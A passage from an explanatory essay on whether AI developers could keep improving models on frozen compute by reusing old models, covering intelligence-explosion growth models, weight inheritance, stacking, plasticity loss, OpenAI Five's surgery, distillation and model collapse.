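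Exponential growth can still be slow. At an α of 1.1, each tenfold increase takes about 24 years. Restoring growth of 4.2-fold a year with compute frozen would require an α of 4.2, which means that last year's model would have to contribute more than four times its own worth to its successor. In the accelerating example, α does not reach 4 until the twentieth model. For growth to keep accelerating, α must also keep rising. If α climbs from 0.5 to 0.9 and stops, the laboratory reaches a higher plateau, and if α stops at 1.5, growth settles into an ordinary exponential.

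In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord derives a similar classification for AI systems that build their own successors. A fixed gain per generation gives linear growth, a gain proportional to current ability gives exponential growth, and a gain that rises more than proportionally gives growth faster than any exponential. Some economic models of this feedback loop imply that capability would reach infinity at a finite date. Ord proves that this cannot happen if each generation takes a fixed amount of time, however quickly the gains increase, because only finitely many generations fit before any given date. The accelerating laboratory in the table is an example. Its growth rate keeps rising, but its capability never becomes infinite because its training runs are yearly.

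An α above 1 would be hard for outside observers to notice while compute is still growing. In the long run, adjusted compute grows by G or α, whichever is larger. If compute grows fivefold a year, an α of 1 gives an advantage of 1.25 and an α of 1.5 gives one of 1.43, but adjusted compute grows fivefold a year in both cases. If compute growth then fell to 1.2-fold a year, adjusted compute growth would slow to 1.2-fold for a developer with an α of 1, but only to 1.5-fold for one with an α of 1.5.

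The same detection problem appears in a different model, in which better AI raises research productivity while further progress gets harder. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the first effect by the second to get a "recursive reproduction number". Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger improvements in later development cycles, and below 1 its effects fade. Adding compute or researchers speeds up progress without moving a developer across this threshold, so fast progress is not evidence that the number is above 1. A developer could also cross the threshold before progress visibly accelerated. Because Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale, a number above 1 corresponds to α rising with capability, and a constant α of 1.5 would give a number of exactly 1.

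### What a carry-over rate above 1 would require

A perfect copy of a model's weights or a perfect imitation of its outputs gives an α of 1. For α to exceed 1, the old model has to help produce something better than itself, and the improvement has to be larger than the same compute would have produced without the old model.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Google DeepMind published in 2017, illustrates how this could work. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by Ord, describes the training as a repeated cycle. A network, which suggests moves and judges positions, played 25,000 games against itself, using thousands of evaluations per move to search possible continuations. The network played much better with this search than without it. The developers then trained the network to predict the search results directly, and the improved network guided the next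 round of searching.

After 36 hours the program overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it defeated that version by 100 games to none. It plateaued after 40 days and 29 million games because the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. Its Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with a little over 3,000 for the best human players.

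The example is limited evidence for an α above 1. In Barnett's terms, all 40 days are a single training run from scratch, and the searches used a lot of compute. The training also relied on the rules of Go to determine who had won. The example does show that a model can help train a better player than itself, provided it has extra time to think and a reliable way to score the result. Ord thinks the same cycle is plausible for language models but warns that it may plateau quickly or take too long per step.

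Results for language models so far look more like an α that falls as the cycle repeats. According to the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model can gain only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them. One study it covers found that self-training reliably beat the original model but levelled off after enough training compute, and that labels from a source known to be correct still gave better results. Another found that language models beyond toy size did not improve when they simply pretrained on their own text. The gains others had reported depended on prompts and filters that people had designed, so some of the new information came from outside the model.

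Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested directly for compounding. A model with 4 billion weights wrote short programs that transform text, such as reformatting names and dates, then trained on the ones that an exact checker confirmed were correct. On the easier tasks, the first round of training raised the share solved within eight attempts by 6.4 percentage points, and the second raised it by 2.3. On harder tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. Across four independent repetitions, the gains slowed as the room for improvement shrank. When Strozzi allowed 64 attempts, the original model overtook the trained one every time, which suggests, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, that training had added no new abilities.

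This was a small model trained for a few rounds on a single kind of task, and Strozzi cites a counterexample. ProRL used much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks and produced models that solved problems the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. An α above 1 requires new abilities of this sort. The gains would still have to recur in every generation, and grow with the model, to produce exponential growth on fixed compute.

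### How well the other premises hold

The assumption that old and new compute simply add up is convenient but probably wrong. In *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, Liew and Kato (2025) found that the longer a base model had already trained, the less it gained from further training, and they predicted that a model trained from scratch would eventually overtake it. Barnett had anticipated that α might change with scale. A decline like this strengthens the case against reuse, because α would fall just as the amount of inherited compute became large.

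An older paper, *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021), provides evidence against this argument. Models trained from scratch on a small dataset stopped improving as they grew larger, while models first trained on a large body of text kept improving. Pretraining in effect multiplied the size of the small dataset. If an old model multiplies the value of new data, its contribution grows with the amount of new data, and no fixed α describes it. But the result concerns tasks for which data are scarce. Barnett's question was about the largest pretraining runs, where new data have so far been plentiful, though the result would matter more there if text ran short.

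The carry-over rate also depends on what the new model is for. In *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Barnett (2024) took a 2.8-billion-weight language model at 15 stages of its pretraining and trained it further on small samples from five datasets. Barnett used 750 runs to estimate a "transfer gap" for each dataset, a term in the scaling law that would remain even after unlimited pretraining. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies from an invented universe. A single α averages over such differences. Two generations of a model could share nearly all their knowledge of mathematics but very little about a subject the developer had just added.

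Barnett's premise of one generation a year is reasonable for large pretraining runs, given Epoch AI's estimate of a nine-month limit. Post-training cycles can be much shorter, and the effect of shortening them depends on α. Suppose the frozen laboratory divides its yearly compute among twelve monthly models. With an α of 1, nothing changes, because the twelve parts add up to the same total. With an α of 0.9 at each handover, the plateau falls from ten years' worth of compute to ten months' worth, because the laboratory must spend compute on relearning twelve times as often. With an α of 1.1, monthly handovers would multiply the model's worth by 3.1 a year instead of 1.1. A shorter cycle therefore helps only a developer whose α is already above 1, and a month's compute may not be enough to sustain the same α as a year's.

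The most doubtful premise is that algorithms improve independently of everything else, since their improvement may depend on the growth of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88% of the efficiency gains that it could explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes save more compute in larger runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the gains that do not depend on scale at only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 9% a year, while the usual estimate of efficiency gains in language models is 2.7-fold a year.

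How much the frozen laboratory's models improve depends heavily on which figure applies. If algorithms kept improving 2.7-fold a year, its tenth model would be worth about 7,600 times its first without reuse and about 12,100 times with perfect reuse. At 9% a year, the tenth model would be worth 2.2 times the first without reuse and 15 times with perfect reuse. Reuse adds relatively little at the faster rate but accounts for most of the progress at the slower one, although total progress is still far smaller at the slower rate.

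The low figure is probably an underestimate. It is extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million weights to much larger ones, and it leaves out improvements in data and post-training. Also, a laboratory whose compute stopped growing at a high level would still get the full benefit of any new method that works best at that level. It would lose only the gains that existing methods yield as training runs get larger.

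Algorithms may also depend on the models themselves, as Barnett acknowledged. If models speed up research, the effect enters the equations through g, the yearly improvement in algorithms. Set α to zero and freeze compute, and the second recurrence's measure of a model trained from scratch, P(n)C(n), gives

A(n) = g × A(n−1)

Here g takes the place of α. If g stays constant, growth is exponential. If better models raise g, growth accelerates even though every model starts from random weights.

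## Inheriting the weights: continued training and enlarging an old model

Barnett's recurrence treats the carry-over rate, α, as a constant between 0 and 1. Researchers can test this for inherited weights by training one model from an old model's weights and another of the same size from scratch, then comparing how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. α is the compute saved by inheritance divided by the compute used to train the old model. In practice α varies widely. It can be far above 1 when the old model is small and lightly trained, and in most experiments it falls as the models train for longer.

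### Continued pretraining

In continued pretraining, a developer starts from an existing base model's weights and continues training the model to predict the next token, typically on billions of tokens of new data. Several commercial models can share one base this way.

The main complication is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. A common schedule raises the rate quickly at the start of pretraining, holds it steady for most of the run and lowers it at the end so that the weights settle. For the finished model to learn much more, the developer has to raise the rate again. The larger steps disturb what the model has already learned, so the loss often rises for a while before it falls. Liew and Kato kept the rate at its final low value instead and got a worse model.

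The other problem is forgetting. A model that trains only on computer code for long enough gets worse at ordinary prose. Developers limit this with replay, which means mixing some of the old data into the new. In one of Liew and Kato's experiments, a quarter of the second-stage data came from the first stage. Developers can also save a copy of the weights before the learning rate falls and continue training from that copy.

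### Enlarging a network

Researchers have grown neural networks from smaller ones since the 1990s, but the modern methods go back to Net2Net (2015), by Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens. When Net2Net enlarges a network, the new network at first gives exactly the same outputs as the old one.

To widen a layer, Net2Net duplicates some of its units. Each unit combines its inputs using its incoming weights and passes the result to the next layer through its outgoing weights. If a unit has an outgoing weight of 0.6, Net2Net adds a second unit with the same incoming weights and gives each an outgoing weight of 0.3. Both units produce the same value, so the next layer receives the same total as before. Developers usually add a little random noise, because two identical units would receive identical updates and never learn different things. To deepen a network, Net2Net inserts layers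 that at first pass their input through unchanged.

Stacking is a cruder way to add depth. To turn a 12-layer model into a 24-layer one, the developer copies all the layers and places the copies on top of the originals. The larger model does not compute the same function as the original, because the copied layers receive the output of layer 12 instead of the input they were trained on. It therefore needs further training before it works properly.

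A newer method for widening deliberately weakens the old weights. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, call it shrink-zero-perturb. It has three steps:

1. Multiply every inherited weight by 0.4.
2. Place each old table of weights in the corner of a larger table and fill the rest with zeros.
3. Add small random noise to all the weights.

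With zeros alone, the new units would produce no output and receive no training signal, so they would never learn. The noise lets them learn, and the shrinking stops the old units from dominating. When Mallik and colleagues enlarged a model from 32 million to 286 million weights, its final loss was 2.76 without the noise and 2.46 with it. In their language models, shrink-zero-perturb also reached a lower loss than Net2Net, so a larger model can benefit from a smaller model's weights without starting with all of the smaller model's abilities.

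### Stacking in larger training runs

In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) tested growth on language models of up to 7 billion weights. They first compared several ways of enlarging a model from 400 million to 1.1 billion weights. Stacking made training 49% faster than starting from scratch, while Net2Net-style widening gave no speed-up.

The 7-billion-weight model began as four stacked copies of a model with a quarter of the layers, which had been trained on 10 billion tokens. With continued training, the stacked model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that a model trained from scratch reached with 300 billion, a speed-up of 54.6%. This figure includes the compute used to train the small model, equivalent to 2.5 billion tokens of training for the large one.

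Using the equivalent of 2.5 billion tokens to train the small model therefore saved about 106 billion, an α of more than 40. That is far above Barnett's limit of 1, but the small model's knowledge probably explains little of the saving. In other tests, stacking a model that had seen just 1 billion tokens already gave a significant speed-up. Stacking seems mainly to make a single training run more efficient, and a developer could get the same benefit by starting each run with a fresh small model.

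The gain did not compound when Du and colleagues repeated the step. They trained a 6-layer model, doubled it, trained it again and doubled it again. The resulting 24-layer model scored 2.4 percentage points lower on average than one that reached the same size in a single step.

Du and colleagues also continued one run far beyond the usual length, training a 410-million-weight model on 750 billion tokens. The speed-up fell from 53% at 400 billion tokens to 31% at 700 billion, but the number of tokens saved rose slightly, from about 139 billion to 166 billion. The percentage fell because the run was longer, as one would expect if inheritance gives a roughly fixed head start. They fitted a curve to the difference in loss and expected some benefit to remain even after 8 trillion tokens.

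### Why more old training lowers the return on new training

Du and colleagues used small models that they had trained briefly for the purpose. A developer that reuses last year's product starts with a model that has had far more training. Liew and Kato did over 450 training runs, on models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, to find out how this extra training changes the result.

Each experiment had two stages. They first trained a base model on ordinary web text and saved copies at different points. They then continued training each copy, either on code or mathematics at the same size, or on web text after enlarging the model. By varying the length of both stages, they could see how the loss depended on each. The formula that fitted best was

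L = A × D₁^(−a₁) × D₂^(−a₂ + a₃ log D₁) + E

L is the loss after the second stage. D₁ is the number of tokens in the old model's training and D₂ the number in the new training. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, and A sets the overall scale. The remaining terms describe how the two stages interact:

- a₁ measures the head start. A larger D₁ makes D₁^(−a₁) smaller, so the second stage begins from a lower loss.
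- a₂ sets the rate at which new training would lower the loss if the old training did not interfere.
- a₃ log D₁ reduces that rate. The more tokens the old model has seen, the less each further increase in D₂ helps.

The net rate of improvement is a₂ − a₃ log D₁. For stacked models that double in size, Liew and Kato estimated a₁ at 0.087, a₂ at 0.119, a₃ at 0.003 and A at 33.4, using natural logarithms. If the old model trained on 10 billion tokens, log D₁ is 23.0 and the net rate is 0.119 − 0.003 × 23.0, or 0.050. Ten times as much new training cuts the reducible part of the loss by 11%. If the old model trained on 1 trillion tokens, log D₁ is 27.6, the net rate is 0.036, and the same increase in new training cuts the reducible part by only 8%.

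The table shows the resulting loss, leaving out E and a term for model size, which are the same in both columns.

| New training (tokens) | Old model with 10 billion tokens | Old model with 1 trillion tokens | Lead of the longer-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 1.272 | 1.209 | 0.063 |
| 1 trillion | 1.134 | 1.113 | 0.021 |
| 10 trillion | 1.011 | 1.024 | −0.013 |

The longer-trained model starts ahead but improves more slowly, and the other model overtakes it at about 3.9 trillion tokens. This figure is unreliable because it is very sensitive to a₃. If a₃ were 0.0033 instead of 0.003, the crossover would come at about 280 billion tokens.

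Liew and Kato looked for this crossover and did not clearly find it. They enlarged a model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion weights, starting from a base trained on 74 billion tokens in one version and 9 billion in the other. The version with the longer-trained base led by 0.0083 after 148 billion tokens of new training and by 0.0043 after 258 billion. In a smaller model with much longer training, random variation between runs was too large to show which version was better.

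The evidence that the return declines is stronger than the evidence for a crossover. For stacking, removing the a₃ term from the formula made its typical error 2.7 times as large. Liew and Kato also tried a formula in which the loss depends only on D₁ + D₂, as it would if old and new training added up. Its errors were 9 to 14 times those of the best formula. Addition could not be expected to fit perfectly, since the second stage used either different data or a larger model, but those are the conditions under which developers reuse weights.

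The decline was much weaker in continued pretraining. For code, raising D₁ from 10 billion to 1 trillion tokens lowered the net rate only from about 0.103 to 0.098. So an old model, at least one of this size, can still learn a new subject at nearly the usual rate.

Returns diminish partly because a well-trained model has already learned the easy patterns. But that would happen even if old and new training simply added up, so it doesn't explain why old training gets in the way. Liew and Kato found that models trained longer in the first stage had larger gradients in the second, meaning that small changes to their weights changed the loss more. Such models may be finely adjusted to their old task and hard to change without damage. This explanation is tentative, since other signs of the same problem, such as the size of the weights, showed no clear trend.

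Liew and Kato also estimated when inheritance stops being worthwhile. Their estimate compares two models of the same final size. One is trained on some number of tokens, doubled in size by stacking, and trained on the same number again. The other starts fresh at the larger size and trains on that number only once. For a model of about 100 billion weights, the two would perform equally well at 13 trillion tokens. The first model's initial 13 trillion tokens would have saved nothing, so α would be zero. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout were both trained on more than 35 trillion tokens, well past this threshold. But the estimate extrapolates to models a hundred times larger than any in the experiments.

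### How far a model can grow

Mallik and colleagues varied how much larger the new model was than the old. They widened language models with 14 million to 1.2 billion weights and trained them on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per weight. Doubling the size worked most reliably. With larger increases, the old weights made up less of the new model, which behaved more like one trained from scratch. Beyond a certain growth factor, training from scratch worked just as well.

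That limit fell as training went on, as the table shows for a model of 287 million weights trained on up to 20 tokens per weight. The middle column leaves the old model's training out of the budget, as would suit someone who downloads the model, and the last column includes it.

| Compute budget (FLOP) | Largest useful growth factor, old model free | Largest useful growth factor, old model's training counted |
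|---|---|---|
| 1.65 × 10¹⁸ | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| 4.01 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 7.54 × 10¹⁸ | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 9.90 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 | 1.0 (no benefit) |

The two columns correspond to two values of α. If the old model's training isn't counted, a tie with training from scratch means α is 0, because inheritance has saved nothing. If it is counted, a tie means α is 1, because inheritance has saved exactly as much training as the old model took. Early in training, α was therefore above 1 for growth factors of up to about 8. By the end, it was below 1 at every growth factor but still above 0 for factors of up to 4.6.

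For developers, the comparison at the end of the run is more relevant. If both models get 20 tokens per weight, doubling the size takes four times the compute, which is close to the fivefold yearly growth at the frontier. Many models also train on far more tokens per weight. The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per weight. Mallik and colleagues recommend inheriting weights mainly for runs of up to 20 tokens per weight and expect training from scratch to work better in longer ones.

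This seems to conflict with the stacking results, where a benefit remained after more than 1,700 tokens per weight. Two differences in method could explain the conflict. Du and colleagues added layers, while Mallik and colleagues widened existing ones. Widening had given little or no speed-up in Du and colleagues' comparison. Du and colleagues also started from a very lightly trained model.

### Old networks that learn less or forget more

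A network that has trained for a very long time can lose some of its ability to learn, which is called loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting, because a network can retain everything it has learned and still learn new things slowly.

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measured plasticity loss in models of 5 million to 314 million weights. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle, up to 48 times for some models. After each cycle they copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model.

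At first, practice with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. The slowdown started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The effects were small, a percent or two in the larger models. The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so sudden changes of data are not the only cause.

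Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues estimated that the decline begins after T blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of weights:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

Because the exponent is below 1, a model with ten times the weights can train on only about 6.7 times as many tokens before the decline begins. The formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Extended to 100 billion weights, far beyond the range of the data, it gives about 80 trillion. A single training run today would not reach that point, but a model that inherited its weights and trained on another 40 trillion tokens each generation would reach it after two.

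A related problem shows up in post-training. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion weights, from different points in its pretraining and taught each to follow instructions. The base model kept improving as pretraining continued. But after instruction training, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. The 3-trillion-token copy was roughly level with copies pretrained on only 1.5 trillion. Models with 7 billion weights did not show this decline within 3 trillion tokens, though they might with more pretraining.

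To find the cause, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights of small models. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had trained for longer. Longer pretraining therefore improves a model but also makes it more fragile, and eventually the damage from later changes outweighs the improvement.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues regard this as loss of plasticity, but Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, conclude nearly the opposite, that overtrained models change too easily and so forget too much. They trace the problem to the end of pretraining, when the falling learning rate lets the weights settle where even small changes raise the loss steeply. In their experiments with four 1-billion-weight models, when two copies of a model had learned the new task equally well, the copy fine-tuned at a lower learning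 rate had kept more of its general ability.

If Rofin and colleagues are right, a developer could avoid much of the problem by continuing from a copy saved before the learning rate fell. Liew and Kato's results support this only in part. Continuing from such a copy roughly halved the interaction term a₃ for stacking but made no difference for continued pretraining on code.

Other remedies act on the weights directly. One is stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero throughout training. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), cited by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, reports that this can make a model learn new tasks better even though its pretraining loss is higher. Developers can also reset units that have become nearly inactive. Choosing between these remedies is hard because neither inactive units nor large weights consistently accompanied the loss of plasticity.

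### OpenAI Five and its rerun

The experiments on language models reuse weights once or twice, but OpenAI did so more than twenty times while training OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team kept a single agent in training for ten months while changing its design, its inputs and the version of the game.

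About every two weeks, OpenAI changed the design of OpenAI Five, its Dota 2 agent, in a process it called surgery. It used Net2Net-style methods to fit the old weights into the new design so that the agent played as well as before, and then resumed training. This let OpenAI move the agent to a new version of the game eight days before its match against the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI Five won 2–0.

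Afterwards the team trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final design and settings.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for the final design | Weights inherited through more than 20 surgeries | Random weights |
| Compute | 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days (about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP) | 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days (about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP) |
| Training period | 10 months | 2 months |
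| Win rate | 99.4% of 7,257 public games | Over 98% against the final OpenAI Five |

Rerun, which was trained from scratch, became far stronger than OpenAI Five with about a fifth of the compute, and it was still improving when the team stopped training it. OpenAI Five had levelled off at a lower skill, so by the end, inheriting weights had produced a weaker model than starting from scratch.

Surgery still made sense while the design was changing. Retraining for two months after each of twenty changes would have taken 40 months, although Berner and colleagues note that the team would then have made fewer changes. The comparison also makes inheriting weights look less efficient than it was, because OpenAI Five's total includes failed experiments and months of training on older versions of the game. Rerun could not have come first, because its design and settings came from what the team had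 learned about training while building OpenAI Five, and that knowledge was the earlier agent's most valuable contribution.

### What the results imply for the carry-over rate

α varied widely in these results, from above 40 for a small starter model in a large run to below 1 when the old model's training was a substantial part of the total. Other cases are close to 1. In one that Liew and Kato cite, researchers converted a model trained on 2 trillion tokens into a sparse model, which uses only some of its weights on each token. After another 0.4 trillion tokens, it matched a sparse model trained from scratch on 2.4 trillion, so none of the value of the original training was lost.

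For a laboratory with frozen compute, the most relevant cases are those with a well-trained old model, because the inherited model has always had at least as much training as the new run will add. If α falls as that training accumulates, progress levels off and the laboratory eventually does better to start again. Stacking has a high α, but this does not help much because it depends on the old model being small and needing little compute to train. Inherited weights keep more of their value when the developer mainly wants to add new data to a model of the same size.

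The main limit of this evidence is its small scale. The largest language-model run that was compared with training from scratch, Du and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model, used about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 40,000 times less than Grok 4. It is unclear whether inheritance becomes more or less useful at larger scales. Larger models kept their plasticity for longer, and Springer and colleagues found no harm to fine-tuning in the 7-billion-weight models they tested. But Liew and Kato estimate that inheritance stops being worthwhile sooner for larger models. Most of the experiments also measured loss on text, which leaves out the abilities that models gain in post-training. Only OpenAI Five involved a long chain of inheritance, and it was a game-playing agent with 159 million weights.

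## Inheriting the outputs: teacher models and synthetic data

A developer who wants a new architecture can benefit from an old model's training without reusing its weights. In distillation, the developer trains a new model, called the student, to match targets produced by the old model, called the teacher. The targets can be the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, or text that the teacher wrote, which is one kind of synthetic data. Relearning takes compute, and the student has no obvious way to become better than its teacher.

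### What a teacher's probabilities contain

In ordinary pretraining, a model learns from the one word that comes next at each position in the text, such as "chocolate" after "I really like". A teacher model gives a probability for every possible next word, which might be 10% for "chocolate", 8% for "music" and almost zero for "gravel". A student model that learns to match these probabilities learns from one sentence what it would otherwise have to piece together from many.

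Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, made the same point about images. A classifier looking at a photograph of a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot". The ratio between the two reflects what the classifier has learned about resemblance, which the plain label "BMW" leaves out. Such small numbers would barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them with a setting called temperature, T:

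q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the network's score for class i and q_i is the resulting probability. Suppose a network classifies a handwritten 2 and assigns a probability of one in a million to "3" and one in a billion to "7". At a temperature of 20, and ignoring the other digits, the probabilities become 54% for "2", 27% for "3" and 19% for "7". The student can now learn that this 2 looks more like a 3 than like a 7.

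On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. In another test, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. After its bias against choosing that digit was corrected, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set.

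The largest effect was in speech recognition. A network trained on 3% of the usual data classified 44.5% of short slices of sound correctly with plain labels and 57.0% with a teacher's probabilities. With all the data and plain labels, it reached 58.9%. The teacher had seen all the data, so its probabilities gave the student most of the benefit of the missing 97%. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) reports that students can even learn facts the teacher had memorised about examples the students never saw.

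None of this depends on how the teacher works inside. Hinton and colleagues proposed thinking of a model's knowledge as the relation between its inputs and outputs, which a network with a quite different design can also learn.

### Kickstarting and reincarnation

Barnett's carry-over rate of 0.9 goes back to *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018). The team, at DeepMind, trained agents on 30 tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, such as finding the way through a maze. A score of 100 represents human performance. A kickstarted agent learns from its own rewards and from a teacher at the same time:

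total loss = reinforcement-learning loss + λ × mismatch with the teacher's action probabilities

The weight λ falls to almost zero during training, so the student first imitates its teacher and later learns from rewards alone. The table shows how a large agent did with and without teachers. A frame is one image from the simulated world.

| How the large agent trained | Frames to reach a score of 30 | Frames to reach a score of 50 | Score after 10 billion frames |
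|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 0.99 billion | 8.14 billion | 51.9 |
| With one small teacher | 0.13 billion | 5.31 billion | 56.9 |
| With a specialist teacher for each task | 0.21 billion | 0.85 billion | 73.8 |

The score of 50 in the bottom row is the famous result, in which the student reached the baseline in about a tenth of the steps. It required a set of specialist teachers, and the comparison leaves out their training. The saving of 7.3 billion frames would give an α of 0.9 only if all the specialists together had trained for about 8 billion frames. With a single small teacher that had trained for 10 billion frames, the student saved 2.8 billion frames in reaching a score of 50, which is an α of 0.28 in frames. The α would be higher in FLOP, because the small network took less compute to run.

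Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning*, proposed making such transfers a normal part of research. They used an old agent for Atari video games, trained for about 220 million frames, to teach a new agent with a much deeper network and a better learning algorithm. After 50 million frames, the new agent nearly matched the same design trained from scratch for 100 million. Measured in frames, α was about 0.23, and it would again be higher measured in FLOP.

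The advantage did not always last. When Agarwal and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run, the student led for 10 million steps before the agent trained from scratch caught up. In a third test, agents steered high-altitude balloons by moving up and down between winds. The teacher had trained for 40 days on a large computer system, and no agent trained from scratch in the 10 to 12 hours available could match it. A student with a new architecture surpassed it, but continuing to train the teacher's own weights worked better still. The teacher had trained over a wider region than the students, and Agarwal and colleagues think its weights retained some of this experience.

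In both papers, students surpassed their teachers only when they also learned from rewards. When Schmitt and colleagues kept λ fixed at 1, the student finished at 41.2, barely above its small teacher's 39.7. When λ fell to zero over the first 2 billion frames, the student reached 60.8. An Atari student that only imitated its teacher also stayed at the teacher's level.

### What distillation costs in pretraining

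Games supply rewards, but in pretraining the student usually has only the text and the teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained language-model teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned only from the teacher's probabilities. Their loss followed

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d × L₀))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^g

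L_S is the student's loss, L_T the teacher's, and L₀ the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. N is the number of weights in the student and D the number of tokens it is trained on. The other letters are constants the team fitted to the data. The teacher's size and training affect the student's loss only by changing the teacher's loss.

The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, which brings the student's loss down towards the teacher's. The two factors before it describe the capacity gap, the finding that a better teacher can produce a worse student. When L_T is far below L₀, the student cannot imitate its teacher well, and the growing imitation error outweighs the benefit of a better teacher.

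*Selective Reincarnation* (Formanek, Shock and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for a simulated running animal. Recordings of the teachers' best performances did not help the students until about halfway through training, while a mixture of good and mediocre performances helped from the start.

The formula always predicts a higher loss for the student than for the teacher, but a few students in the experiments did better than their teachers. The formula's typical error is about 1%, so it could miss a small advantage for the student.

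The cost has three parts. At six operations per weight and token for training and two for a prediction, it is roughly

6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

for training the student, running the teacher on the student's data, and training the teacher, where N_T and D_T are the teacher's weights and training tokens. Take a student with 1 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, and a teacher with 4 billion weights and 80 billion tokens. Training the student takes 0.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, the teacher's predictions 0.8 × 10²¹, and the teacher's own training 1.9 × 10²¹. For the total, the developer could have trained the student in the ordinary way on about 550 billion tokens.

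Busbridge and colleagues found that when the teacher already existed, distillation beat ordinary training up to a certain compute budget, which was higher for larger students. Above that budget, ordinary training always caught up. When the budget included the teacher's training, ordinary training always gave the better model. In Barnett's terms, a teacher saves its student less compute than the teacher's own training took, so α is below 1, and α falls to zero as the student trains for longer. A company can still save compute overall by distilling one teacher into a family of small models, but a chain in which each model has a single successor does not have this advantage.

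For a leading developer, the available teacher is usually last year's weaker model. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker teachers can improve stronger students in language-model pretraining. The gains were larger and more consistent on downstream tasks and unfamiliar kinds of text than on text like the training data. An old model can therefore be of some use in training a better one, though this is still far from an α above 1.

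### Model collapse

The strongest evidence against relying on outputs comes from training each model on text from the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied this process in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* and called the result model collapse. Rare things disappear first, and eventually the models produce a narrow range of outputs that barely resembles the original data.

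The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes a thousand sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions it. If the next model sees only these sentences, neither it nor its successors can recover the fact. Errors also build up because a network may be unable to represent the data exactly and its training may not find the best fit. For data that follow a bell curve, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance shrinks to zero if the process continues for long enough with samples of a fixed size.

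They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million weights, on Wikipedia articles. Each fine-tuned model then generated a replacement dataset of the same size to train the next generation. When no original data remained, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-perplexity used earlier, so loss rose by about 0.34. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation continued with text about something "translated into more than 100" languages. When each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

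### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep their old data when they add new text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested both replacing the old data and adding to it. They trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new set of stories, and trained the next model from random weights. They also analysed linear regression, a simple statistical model in which they could calculate how the error grows.

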